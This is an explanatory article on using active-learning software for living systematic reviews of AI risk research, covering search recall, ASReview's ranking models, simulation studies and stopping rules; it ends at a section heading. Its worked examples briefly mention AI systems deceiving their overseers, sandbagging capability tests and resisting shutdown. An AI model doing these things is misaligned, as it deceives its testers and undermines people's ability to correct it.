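# Can machine-assisted living reviews keep the evidence on AI risk trustworthy?

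## Systematic reviews, living reviews and the AI risk literature

A systematic review searches for all studies on a question by a stated method and selects among them by stated criteria. Medical researchers developed the form so that a doctor choosing a treatment could rely on every trial of it rather than the few that one expert remembered. A living review is a systematic review that its authors intend to update as new studies appear. In a machine-assisted review, software ranks or judges the search results so that people read fewer of them.

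Research on AI risk covers the harms that AI systems cause or might cause, from discrimination to loss of human control. The field now has its own databases, including the AI Risk Repository and TERRA. The evidence base of a database or review is the set of studies or documents that it includes and that others rely on. A relevant study can be lost at several points before it reaches the evidence base, often without anyone noticing.

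### From question to synthesis

A systematic review begins with a question narrow enough to search for. In medicine, reviewers usually state it as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, do adults with diabetes who take a certain drug have fewer heart attacks than those who take a placebo? The reviewers then write a protocol, which fixes the methods before anyone has seen the results, and many teams register it publicly so that readers can see any later changes.

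Next, a librarian or reviewer combines the main concepts and their synonyms into a search query, runs it in several databases and removes duplicates. Each result is a record, usually a title and abstract. In screening, reviewers decide which records meet the inclusion criteria, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. They extract the data from the studies that remain and judge how far each study's design can be trusted. Finally, they synthesize the results as a pooled statistical estimate if the studies measured the same thing, or as a table, map or narrative if they did not.

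In *ARISMA*, a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) say that hidden bias often begins with the search. A colleague can find a wrongly rejected record in the screening log, but a paper that the search missed leaves no record to check. They therefore want reviewers to list a few papers that the search should find, and to revise the query until it finds enough of them. They apply the same test to queries written by language models. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on 10,346 queries from a registry of health reviews wrote searches that found a median of 85% of the relevant studies, but librarians thought the queries were useful only as a starting point.

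The test is limited because the list can contain only papers that somebody already knows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The review team selected 112 studies through database searches and by following citations, then added seven influential papers that both methods had missed. Some of the seven used older vocabulary, and others were not indexed in the chosen databases. The team could add them because they were well known, but nobody knows how many obscure papers the search missed for the same reasons.

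### What makes a review living

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed living reviews in 2014 to reduce the delay in getting new evidence into systematic reviews. According to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, they had found that a study's results typically took 2.5 to 6.5 years to appear in a published systematic review. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews lacked evidence that could have changed their conclusions.

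A living review differs from an ordinary updated review because its team watches for new studies continually, not just at each revision. According to *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, guidance from Cochrane, the international network that produces many of the reviews used in health care, calls for active monitoring, immediate inclusion of important new evidence, and a current notice telling readers whether new evidence has turned up. Few teams produced living reviews before the pandemic. The *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, an addition to the reporting checklist that most systematic reviews follow, reports that more living reviews came out in 2020 and 2021 than in all the years before 2020.

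Living systematic reviews best suit high-priority topics with substantial uncertainty and frequent publications, according to *Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews*. AI risk fits that description well. However, a review is called "living" because its team intends to keep updating it, and teams differ in how long they do so.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

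Suppose that a search returns 1,000 records, that 20 of them are relevant, and that a screener selects 100 for a closer look.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Rejected | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are relevant, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the screener found, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Precision is the share of selected records that are relevant, here 19 of 100, or 19%.

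Accuracy is a poor guide when prevalence is this low. The screener in the table made 918 correct decisions out of 1,000, but rejecting every record would have produced 980 correct decisions and found no relevant studies. Low prevalence also makes recall hard to measure, because missing one of only 20 relevant records lowers recall by five percentage points.

Recall and precision can be measured for searches too. Swab (2026) took ten completed reviews and counted how many of their included studies a search of one database had retrieved. Recall ranged from 14%, for a review of reproductive coercion, to 96%, for a review of the safety of a class of diabetes drugs. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 14%. One of the ten reviews concerned AI ethics. Its search of Scopus, a large multidisciplinary database, returned 18,663 records, including 36 of the 43 included studies, for a recall of 84% and a precision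 of 0.2%. When Swab narrowed the education terms in that search to universities and colleges, it returned 9,561 records and recall fell to 65%.

The precision of a search is the share of relevant records among those that screeners must read, so anyone screening the larger set would have found about two relevant records in every thousand. Swab's recall figures may understate what review teams achieve, because teams search several databases and their combined recall is higher than that of any one. The figures may also be too high, because Swab could count only studies that the finished reviews had included, which leaves out any study that every search missed.

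### Coverage as a product of three shares

A review's overall coverage is the share of all relevant studies now available that its latest published version includes. It is the product of three other shares:

overall coverage = search recall × screening recall × currency

A review's currency is the share of relevant studies now available that had appeared by the time of the last search for its latest published version. Search recall measures whether that search found them.

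Suppose a review has a search recall of 0.80, a screening recall of 0.95 and a currency of 0.70. If 1,000 relevant studies exist today, 700 of them had appeared when the team last searched. The search retrieved 560 of those, and the screeners kept 532. The review therefore covers about 53% of the relevant studies, the product of the three figures, although its screening was as good as most teams hope for.

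Perfect screening would add only 28 studies. Raising the recall of the search to 0.95 would add about 100, and rerunning the same search today, with the same screening, would add 228. Coverage can never exceed the smallest of the three shares, so no screening method, human or machine, can make up for a weak search or an out-of-date review.

The multiplication is exact only if each share is calculated from the studies that passed the previous step. Published figures seldom meet this condition. A team may test its search on famous papers and take its screening recall from an experiment on another topic, in which case the product is a rough estimate. The shares can also affect one another. In a field where new terms keep appearing, an old query misses a larger share of new papers than of old ones, so rerunning it makes the review more current but lowers its search recall. Coverage also counts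 every study equally, whether it is decisive or trivial.

### What counts as evidence on AI risk

Someone reviewing the evidence on a drug can often consider only randomised trials. No single kind of study dominates the AI risk literature in that way, and much of it does not report a study at all.

Most of the peer-reviewed work consists of experiments on models. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 94% relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and 38% analysed the internal workings of models. Only 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. This evidence mostly shows how particular models behave in tests, and developers may replace those models before a review includes the papers about them.

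Evidence of harm in actual use comes largely from incident reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper describes these counts as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. The rise is also hard to interpret, because more harm, wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists would each increase the count.

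Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests they ran on it before release. A system card may contain the only public results for an important model, but the company that sells the model wrote it, and it usually appears on the company's website rather than in a research database. Risk taxonomies sort possible harms into categories. They can show what experts worry about, but ten taxonomies that list the same risk are not ten observations of it, and the risk may have been copied from one to another. Theoretical arguments contain no data to extract, and the usual checklists for judging trial quality do not apply to them. An example is the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off because it could not otherwise reach its goal.

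Many such arguments first appear as forum posts, and so does some empirical work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of conference papers, is a post on the forum LessWrong, where a search of research databases would not find it. According to the post, conference proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. The gap is widest on the risks that worry many people most. Silva found only 28 papers in six years on four topics combined: controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

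Reviewers can handle this mixture by ranking the sources. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey maintained as a living review, puts preprints with substantial experiments in a third tier of sources, and position papers, project reports and blogs in a fourth. Ranking lets a team include informal sources without giving them as much weight as tested results. The tiers are a crude guide to quality, though, since a company's report may contain better experiments than a conference paper.

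AI risk research lacks the infrastructure that medicine has built for finding evidence. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before it enrols patients, so a reviewer can look for trials that began but never reported results. Medical databases label articles with terms from a controlled vocabulary, and trial abstracts follow a standard outline. Nobody keeps a comparable register of experiments on AI models, so a test with a dull or embarrassing result can go unpublished and leave no public record.

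*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) took 1,775 papers on AI ethics from the proceedings of two conferences. To get 1,780 papers on AI safety, it had to extend an existing collection by hand with the work of 35 research labs and individual authors. The recall of such a collection depends on which labs and authors are included.

Terminology also causes problems. Silva notes that "alignment" can mean fitting a model to human values or lining up two images, and that "bias" can be statistical or social. A broad query therefore returns a lot of irrelevant material. The 14% recall for reproductive coercion suggests that health research has problems with terminology too. Whether a topic has established terms probably matters more than its discipline.

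Most tests of review software come from medicine. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) draws on 888 papers about automating reviews, of which 62% are from the life sciences and medicine and 16% from engineering and technology. The results of these tests should apply best to AI papers that report an experiment and have a conventional abstract. They are much less useful for system cards and forum posts, which often have no abstract to screen.

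### The growth of the literature

Much AI risk research appears first, or only, on arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 35 of the 112 studies in the review of safety cases. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced new limits on behalf of arXiv and gave the figures behind them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026.

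From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month, a cap that Boboris called a stopgap. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quoted arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. Submissions still rose in October, to a then-record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This total covers every subject on arXiv, and one month is too short to judge the cap.

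An earlier arXiv restriction affects AI risk research more directly. Since late 2025, the site's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review, The Decoder reported. Theoretical arguments about AI risk are often position papers, so more of them may now appear on forums and company websites. Teams also can't post a new review in that section of arXiv until a journal or conference has accepted it.

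Counts of AI safety papers show steeper growth than arXiv as a whole. The ten conferences in Silva's count accepted 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The LessWrong count covers only three machine learning conferences, which had 9 papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three still to come. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, puts the number of AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, while the LessWrong count has 215 for 2019 to 2023. ETO searched hundreds of millions of articles and used a very broad definition of AI safety, on the ground that no authoritative one exists. The gap comes partly from the number of outlets searched and partly from the definition. Because the definition determines which studies are relevant, two reviews with different definitions could each reach 95% recall and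 have few studies in common.

At this rate of growth, a review goes out of date quickly. In the LessWrong data, three quarters of the safety papers published since 2019 are from 2025 or 2026. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a refresh of its research dashboard, but the new data covered only research published from 2019 to 2024. Narrower topics can move even faster. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews the risks that AI assistants pose to people other than their user, and 38 of its 58 papers came out in the first nine months of 2026. If its search had stopped at the end of 2025, the review would have missed those 38 papers and had a currency of 0.34 by September.

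Screening records for frequent updates takes time. At one record a minute, the rate Swab assumes, one person would need 311 hours to screen the 18,663 records of the AI ethics search. Two people usually judge each record independently, which would double the total hours.

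## How active learning orders papers for screening

Active learning shortens screening by changing the order in which people read the records. A model ranks the unread records by how likely they are to be relevant, a person judges the top ones, and the model retrains on each judgement. If the ranking works, nearly all the relevant records come up early, and the reviewers can stop with most of the records unread. They will miss any relevant record ranked below the point where they stop, usually without finding out.

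### The loop in ASReview

ASReview is an open-source screening program that researchers at Utrecht University first released in 2019. As de Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASReview LAB v.2*, it works in a cycle:

1. The reviewers load the titles and abstracts from their search. They can mark a few records as relevant or irrelevant in advance, and these seed labels are the model's first training data. Without seeds, the program shows records at random until the reviewers have found at least one of each kind.
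2. A feature extractor turns each title and abstract into a row of numbers.
3. A classifier trains on the judged records and gives each unread record a score. Because relevant records are scarce, the program gives them extra weight in training.
4. The program sorts the unread records by score and shows the top one to a person, who marks it relevant or irrelevant.
5. The classifier retrains in the background with the new label and reorders the pile, while the person carries on reading.

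The cycle repeats until the team stops or runs out of records. Starting with randomly chosen records can be slow. In the AI ethics search that Swab examined, a screener would have to read about 500 of them, on average, to find the first relevant one.

ASReview's default model has changed, and some recent papers still describe the old one. According to ASReview's *AI Models* documentation, the default is now ELAS u4, which combines a way of weighting words called TF-IDF with a classifier called a support vector machine. It always shows the highest-ranked record next. The previous default, now called ELAS u3, used TF-IDF with naive Bayes, a simpler classifier. The release page for ASReview 3.0.8 lists duplicate hiding and editable tags as version 3's new features, but no new ranking model. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) still call the naive Bayes version the default, and rebuilt it to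 run in a web browser for their *TiAb Review Plugin*. Most published tests also used that version, so their results apply only indirectly to the current program.

### Turning abstracts into numbers

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores each word in an abstract by multiplying the number of times it occurs there by a weight, which is larger for words that occur in fewer records. In the basic version, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of records to the number that contain the word.

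Suppose a pile has 10,000 records. "Model" appears in 8,000 of them, and "sandbagging", the term for an AI system's deliberate underperformance in a test, appears in 10. The weights are ln(10,000/8,000) = 0.22 and ln(10,000/10) = 6.9, so one use of "sandbagging" counts about 31 times as much as one use of "model".

The current default also counts pairs of adjacent words. This should help with ambiguous terms such as "alignment", because "image alignment" and "value alignment" are different pairs.

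TF-IDF treats two words as unrelated even when they mean the same thing. Sentence embeddings are meant to fix this. A language model converts the whole abstract into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An abstract about "sandbagging" can therefore get a list similar to that of one about "deliberate underperformance", although this is less likely if the term came into use after the model was trained.

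Embeddings have improved ASReview's results only slightly. De Bruin's team simulated a review of post-traumatic stress disorder in which 38 of 4,455 records were relevant. A reviewer would have had to read about 271 records to find all 38 with the current default, and about 267 with an embedding model. Computing the embeddings took about 15 minutes on a laptop, while TF-IDF took seconds.

### A relevant abstract near the bottom

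Naive Bayes is simple enough to work through by hand. For each word in a record, it divides how often the word occurs in the relevant records judged so far by how often it occurs in the irrelevant ones. It then multiplies these ratios as if the words were independent, which is why it is called "naive".

Suppose a team is reviewing studies of AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. The table shows how often six words occur in the records the team has judged. Adding one to every count keeps a single zero from making the whole product zero. This example uses plain counts instead of TF-IDF weights, and each column adds up to 28, so the totals cancel out.

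| Word | Uses in relevant records | Uses in irrelevant records | Ratio after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| deception | 9 | 0 | 10/1 = 10 |
| oversight | 7 | 1 | 8/2 = 4 |
| model | 11 | 11 | 12/12 = 1 |
| benchmark | 1 | 7 | 2/8 = 1/4 |
| accuracy | 0 | 9 | 1/10 |
| sandbagging | 0 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |

The classifier now scores five unread records. The share of relevant records in the pile affects every score equally, so it doesn't change their order.

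| Rank | Subject of the record | Words from the list | Score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models that lie to their overseers | deception, oversight, model | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | Oversight of banks' risk models | oversight, model | 4 | No |
| 3 | A translation benchmark | model, benchmark | 1/4 | No |
| 4 | Sandbagging in capability tests | sandbagging, model, benchmark, accuracy | 1/40 | Yes |
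| 5 | Image recognition | model, benchmark, accuracy (twice) | 1/400 | No |

The sandbagging paper is relevant, because a model that fails a test on purpose deceives the people testing it. But no judged record contains the word "sandbagging", so it has no effect on the score. The paper's other words are typical of benchmark papers the team has rejected, so the paper scores only 1/40. In a pile of thousands, every record with a higher score would come before it.

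The current default, a linear support vector machine, has the same weakness. It learns a weight for each word from the judged records, and a word that appears in none of them gets a weight of zero. A rare word's high TF-IDF value makes no difference, because the program multiplies it by that zero.

Finding one relevant paper moves similar papers up the ranking. If someone happens to read the sandbagging paper and marks it relevant, a second paper with the same four words rises from 1/40 to about 1/10. It still ranks below the translation benchmark, but each further sandbagging paper the team finds would raise the remaining ones.

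### Why the ranking favours familiar papers

In *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews*, Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018) described a problem with ranking papers by relevance alone. People mostly read papers like those they have already accepted. Their judgements become the next training data, which therefore contains few examples of other kinds of relevant paper.

Their remedy was to multiply the relevance score by a novelty score:

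priority = probability of relevance × novelty

To measure novelty, they described each record as a mixture of 300 automatically detected topics and found the three main directions in which the topics of the judged records varied. A record scored high on novelty if these directions captured little of its mixture. People judged 25 records per round, chosen by the combined score, until the judged records covered 150 topics. The program then went back to ranking by relevance.

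Singh's team simulated this method on 12 finished reviews from clinical medicine, public health and animal research. In nine of them, a version of the method saved more work than either ranking by relevance alone or starting with the most uncertain records. It found fewer relevant papers than relevance ranking at first, because the reviewers spent time on unfamiliar topics, but overtook it later.

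ASReview's documentation lists no novelty score, but users can have the program mix in 5% random or uncertain records. Random records are unlikely to help when very few records are relevant. If 0.2% are relevant, as in the AI ethics search, someone who reads 1,000 records with 5% chosen at random sees 50 random records, which contain 0.1 relevant ones on average.

Another option is to switch models partway through. Teijema, Hofstee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Active learning-based systematic reviewing using switching classification models*. They used a review of psychological theories of depressive relapse, with 46,376 records and 63 relevant papers. They say relevant papers can form clusters, and a model may start finding the papers in a cluster only after a person has judged one of them.

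Naive Bayes started with ten relevant papers as seeds, which left 53 to find. The simulation paused after 50 irrelevant records in a row. By then, a reviewer would have read 326 records and found 40 of the 53 papers. A reviewer who took that run as a signal to stop would have missed the other 13, about a fifth of the review's 63 relevant papers.

Switching to another model at that point nearly always found more papers than continuing with naive Bayes, especially if the new model represented the text differently. Classifiers that used the same representation found the papers in much the same order, so changing only the classifier had less effect on the order. Switching brought no average gain when the simulation began with logistic regression and sentence embeddings, the best model for this review. But a team rarely knows the best model for a new set of papers, and ASReview lets users change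 models at any time without losing their judgements. The evidence for switching comes from only one review.

### Work saved at 95% recall

The usual measure of a ranking is work saved over sampling at 95% recall, or WSS95. In its simplest form, it is the share of records left unread when the reviewers have found 95% of the relevant ones:

WSS95 = 1 − (records read to reach 95% recall ÷ all records)

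In one case study in *AIM review tool* (Mena, Rituerto-González and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer would have had to read 2,448 of 16,660 records. The WSS95 is therefore 1 − 2,448/16,660 = 0.853, or about 85%.

Some papers subtract another five percentage points, because reading in random order would also reach 95% recall, on average, with 5% of the records unread. That definition gives a result of about 80%. Singh's formula leaves out the subtraction and Teijema's figures appear to include it, so a small difference between two published results may come from different definitions.

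WSS95 also depends on prevalence. Even with a perfect ranking, the reviewer must screen 95% of the relevant records, so the simple form of WSS95 cannot exceed 1 − 0.95 × prevalence. This limit is 52.5% if half the records are relevant and 99.8% if 0.2% are. Kataoka and colleagues cite field data in which a typical review screens 2,928 records and includes about 1% of them, so the limit is high for most reviews.

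The measure does not show which relevant records make up the missing 5%. They could be minor papers scattered across the topic, or all the papers on one kind of risk.

### Tests on finished reviews

Nearly all the evidence on ranking comes from simulations. Researchers take a finished review, hide its decisions from the program and run the loop, supplying the stored decision whenever a person would judge a paper. *Simulation-based active learning for systematic reviews*, a scoping review, found 60 relevant studies among 1,887 records. The reviewers screened the records with ASReview, so they may have missed studies that the program ranked low.

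Many of these simulations use SYNERGY, an open collection of screening decisions from 26 reviews, including the PTSD review and one on software faults. According to *Autodiscover* (2026), a paper on the early stages of active learning, the number of relevant papers per review ranges from 9 to 583. In a review with nine, 95% recall requires finding all of them.

De Bruin's team tuned ASReview's current default model on 24 SYNERGY reviews. The model's average loss, a measure of how far a ranking falls short of a perfect one, was 24.1% lower than that of the old default. In the PTSD review, the number of records reviewers would need to screen to find every relevant paper fell from about 542 to 271. The improvement may be smaller on a new topic because the team tuned and tested the model on the same 24 reviews, changing only the starting papers.

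An older study, *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews*, compared several models on six reviews. Every model reached 95% recall before a reviewer had read 40% of the records.

The most relevant test for AI risk research, where abstracts vary, also comes from medicine. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews of treatments with reviews of prognosis, which ask how a disease is likely to develop. Reports of treatment trials tend to have well-structured abstracts, while those of prognosis studies vary much more. The team ran ASReview 200 times on each of six treatment reviews and six prognosis reviews, starting from ten relevant and ten irrelevant records.

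| | Treatment reviews | Prognosis reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.3% to 2.1% | 7.1% to 26.6% |
| WSS95 | 61% to 90% | 32% to 60% |
| Precision at 95% recall | 2% to 6% | 12% to 40% |

Most of the difference in savings came from prevalence. When Spiero's team drew samples of equal size with 50 relevant records each, WSS95 was 45% to 87% for treatment reviews and 36% to 74% for prognosis reviews. Varied abstracts therefore seem to make ranking somewhat worse, but still useful. Broader research questions had no clear effect, although the team had only two prognosis reviews at each level of breadth.

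Mena and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prevalence with their program, AIM Review. They simulated screening in six reviews: three from psychology and psychiatry, and one each from computer science, endocrinology and environmental health. WSS95 ranged from 20% to 95%, and it appeared to depend on the share of relevant papers rather than the field. One computer science review is too few to show whether this holds for AI papers.

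The two studies differ on how much the choice of model matters. Spiero's team found little difference between five combinations of text representation and classifier. In one of Mena's reviews, WSS95 was 37% with one embedding model and 92% with a combination of six text representations. A team with a new topic therefore can't assume that any reasonable model will work well.

A model that stops learning too soon can miss relevant records, as an early evaluation of Abstrackr shows. Abstrackr, a web tool from the early 2010s, ranked records as people judged them and then predicted which of the remaining ones were relevant. In *Technology-assisted title and abstract screening for systematic reviews*, Gates, Johnson and Hartling (2018) tested it on four medical projects, three times each, and stopped reading as soon as it made predictions. The median workload saving was 67%, but Abstrackr wrongly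 rejected a median of 12.6% of the records that human screeners had accepted.

In three trials for the diabetes project, Abstrackr made its predictions after people had judged an average of 323 of about 47,000 records. It saved 88% of the work but missed 16, 20 and 25 of the 205 studies in the final review. The trials used the same set of records but started with different ones, apparently chosen at random, so a team that ran the tool once could not have known whether another run would have missed more or fewer studies. Current programs reduce this risk by retraining throughout screening, as long as people keep reading records.

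Few tests have been done outside medicine, partly because data are scarce. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) identifies only one other collection of reviews from outside biomedicine. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) now offers 1,212 reviews with their search strategies and references, which should allow tests in the field closest to AI risk.

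### Hard-to-find papers

Average reductions in screening work hide the few relevant papers that a model ranks far below the other relevant ones. Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024) studied these papers in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, using the SYNERGY review on predicting software faults. The review had 5,920 records, of which 48 were relevant. For each relevant paper, they counted the records a reviewer would have to read before reaching it and averaged the count over ten models.

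The easiest relevant paper to find came up after 26 records on average, and the second hardest after 467. The hardest came up after 1,682, more than a quarter of all the records, though this figure varied widely between models. Under nearly every model, it was the last relevant paper to appear. A reviewer who stopped after a long run of irrelevant records could easily have missed it.

The choice of text representation affected these positions more than the choice of classifier, which agrees with the results on switching models. The starting paper made almost no difference to when the hardest paper to find came up. When Byrne's team began with each of the other relevant papers in turn, using the old ASReview default, it appeared after about 1,318 records, with a standard deviation of only 20. The starting paper might matter more in a set of records with more distinct clusters.

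Mena's figures also show how much reading it can take to find the last few relevant papers. The last column of this table is calculated from the savings the team reported at 100% recall.

| Records in the review | Read to reach 95% recall | Read to reach 100% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16,660 | 2,448 | about 4,230 |
| 5,536 | 457 | about 1,180 |
| 729 | 561 | about 630 |

In the review with 5,536 records, finding the last 5% of relevant papers took more reading than finding the first 95%.

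Byrne's team did not investigate why some relevant papers were the hardest to find, but it suggests that their abstracts may differ from those of the other relevant papers, or that the original reviewers may have wrongly marked them as relevant. It also cites a study of medical guidelines in which papers with clearer and more coherent abstracts came up sooner.

Many AI risk papers seem likely to be hard to find. Authors coin new terms for old concerns, and fields such as economics and security describe the same risk in different words. In at least one AI risk review, the ranking placed a key paper far down the list. Byrne's team deleted one of its nearly 6,000 records because it had no abstract. Losing one record hardly matters in a set that size, but the same rule would remove many system cards and forum posts from a review of AI risk.

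### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation replays a finished review, so it contains only the records the original search retrieved. A ranking can therefore reach 100% recall in a simulation even if the search missed half the relevant literature.

It also treats the original reviewers' decisions as correct. Spiero and colleagues point out that tired screeners make mistakes and tend to include too much. If the original team wrongly rejected a relevant paper, a model scores better for ranking that paper low. Their simulation also counted a record as relevant if it had passed the title and abstract stage, so the results do not show how many studies in the finished reviews a team would have missed. Newer comparisons can have the same problem of relying on the original decisions. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, a 2026 study of literature on dementia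 care, compared ASReview's results with the original manual decisions.

Simulations often use cleaner data than a live review has. Before running theirs, Teijema and colleagues added missing abstracts, removed duplicates and corrected wrong labels in two rounds of checks. A team screening new records has to train its model on first judgements, including the mistaken ones. The stored labels used in a simulation also stay the same whatever order the records appear in, while a person might read less carefully after a hundred irrelevant abstracts in a row.

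Simulations often start with more known relevant papers than a new review would have. Both Spiero's team and Teijema's seeded their model comparisons with ten relevant papers. One of Spiero's treatment reviews had too few relevant papers for this, so the team left it out of the main analysis. An emerging AI risk might have fewer than ten known papers, in which case the excluded review would have been the closest match.

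Teijema, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) report more than 29,000 runs in *Large-scale simulation study of active learning models for systematic reviews* and argue that simulations on this scale should be the standard for comparing models. More runs make such comparisons more precise, but they do not remove labelling errors or gaps in the search, because every run on a given review repeats them.

Finally, researchers running a simulation can see where the last relevant record is. Teijema's 2023 team ended each run of its model comparison there to save computing time, and acknowledged that nobody could do this in a real review. Calculating WSS95 also requires the total number of relevant records, which is needed to tell when recall has reached 95%. A team screening a new set of records must decide when to stop without knowing that number.

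## Rules for deciding when to stop screening

Ranking records saves a team work only if it stops screening before it has read them all. To judge whether stopping is safe, the team would need to know its recall, the share of all relevant papers that it has found. But it can learn how many relevant papers there are only by reading every record.

Yu and Menzies (2018) call this the total recall problem in *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering*. They also find it elsewhere, such as when lawyers search large document collections for evidence or engineers search a program for insecure files. Most proposed stopping rules rely on signs that relevant records are running out. A few use statistics to limit how many relevant records a team can have missed.

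### Signs that relevant papers are running out

The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, often 50 or 100. A good ranking puts the relevant records first, so a long run without one suggests that few are left. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, object that this reasoning ignores how many records remain unread. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a team that stops with 500 unread would miss 10 relevant papers, and one that stops with 9,000 unread would miss 180. A better ranking can even increase the number missed, because the team reaches its run of irrelevant records sooner and leaves more unread.

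*When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of why people join organised crime groups. The team had 35,353 records and stopped screening after 100 irrelevant ones in a row, having read about 2,900. It then checked the reference lists of the studies it had included and found other relevant papers among the records it had left unread.

Other teams read a fixed share of the records, such as 5% or 10%, or stop when their time runs out. These rules let them budget in advance. But the right share depends on how well the ranking works for that topic, which nobody knows beforehand.

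A team can also estimate the total number of relevant records. It reads a random sample before the ranking starts, works out what share of the sample is relevant and multiplies that share by the number of records in the full set. Then it reads in ranked order until it has found that many relevant records, or 95% of that number.

The weakness of this rule is sampling error. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen consider a pile of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a random sample of 1,000. The sample contains 25 relevant records on average, and each of them represents 20 in the pile. If it happens to contain 24, the estimate is 480, and a team that stops at 95% of 480 has found 456 papers, or 91% of the true total. If it contains 30, the estimate is 600, and the team reads the whole pile because its target of 570 is more than the 500 relevant papers there. They calculate that in this example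 the rule stops too early 48% of the time and saves no work 29% of the time. It meets the target and saves some work in the remaining 23%.

The estimate is even less useful when few records are relevant. In Swab's AI ethics search, 36 of 18,663 records were relevant. A random sample of 1% of all the records would have about a 70% chance of including no relevant ones.

The knee method uses the discovery curve, a graph of relevant papers found against records read. The curve climbs steeply at first and flattens as relevant papers become scarce. As Yu and Menzies explain, the software finds the bend and divides the slope before it by the slope after it. The team stops screening when this ratio passes a threshold. If the first 400 records contained 40 relevant papers and the next 600 contained three, the slopes would be 0.1 and 0.005, and the ratio would be 20.

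The curve can flatten and then climb again. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) often saw such plateaus in early simulations, and most stopping rules ended the screening there. They suspect that the ranking model gets stuck until it reaches a new group of relevant papers. The review of depressive relapse that Teijema and colleagues studied had such a plateau when about a fifth of its relevant papers were still unread.

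### Simulations of three simple rules

Kempny's team tested three of these rules: the run of irrelevant records, the fixed share and the estimated total. They simulated 35,000 screenings in ASReview, 7,000 for each of five reviews in the SYNERGY collection. Each simulation trained the model on a random sample of 1% to 30% of the records, then screened in ranked order. The table gives the team's figures for the longest run as numbers of records, converted from percentages.

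| Subject of the review | Records | Relevant | Share read to find the last relevant paper, average (range) | Longest run of irrelevant records between relevant ones, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vessel disease and dementia | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% (0.1% to 4.4%) | about 100 |
| Software fault prediction | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% (1.8% to 22.4%) | about 840 |
| Older cancer patients' role in treatment decisions | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% (6.3% to 53.3%) | about 450 |
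| Treatments for Wilson disease | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% (4.2% to 60.1%) | about 900 |
| The drug emicizumab | 975 | 74 | 76.9% (18.9% to 94.5%) | about 140 |

No fixed percentage of records to screen suits all five reviews. Reading 10% would have been more than enough for the dementia review and far too little for the emicizumab review. The longest run of irrelevant records averaged well over 50 in every review, so a team that stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row would often have missed at least one relevant record.

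Stopping once the estimated total of relevant papers had been found worked in only 2% of the simulations. In about 40%, the estimate was too high, so a team would have read every record without reaching it. The rule missed one relevant paper in 22% of simulations and between two and 84 in another 36%.

Kempny and colleagues counted a rule as successful only if it found every relevant paper, which is a stricter aim than 95% recall. In four of the five reviews, a team could miss one paper and still have a recall above 95%. Many teams would therefore accept some of the results that Kempny and colleagues counted as failures.

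In another respect, the study may understate the reading required. The shares in the table appear to leave out the random sample at the start, which a real team would also have to read. In the dementia review, no simulation needed more than 4.4%, although some began with a sample of 30%. The simulations also used ASReview 1.6.1 with its default model, so the exact figures may not hold for the current version.

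### The SAFE procedure

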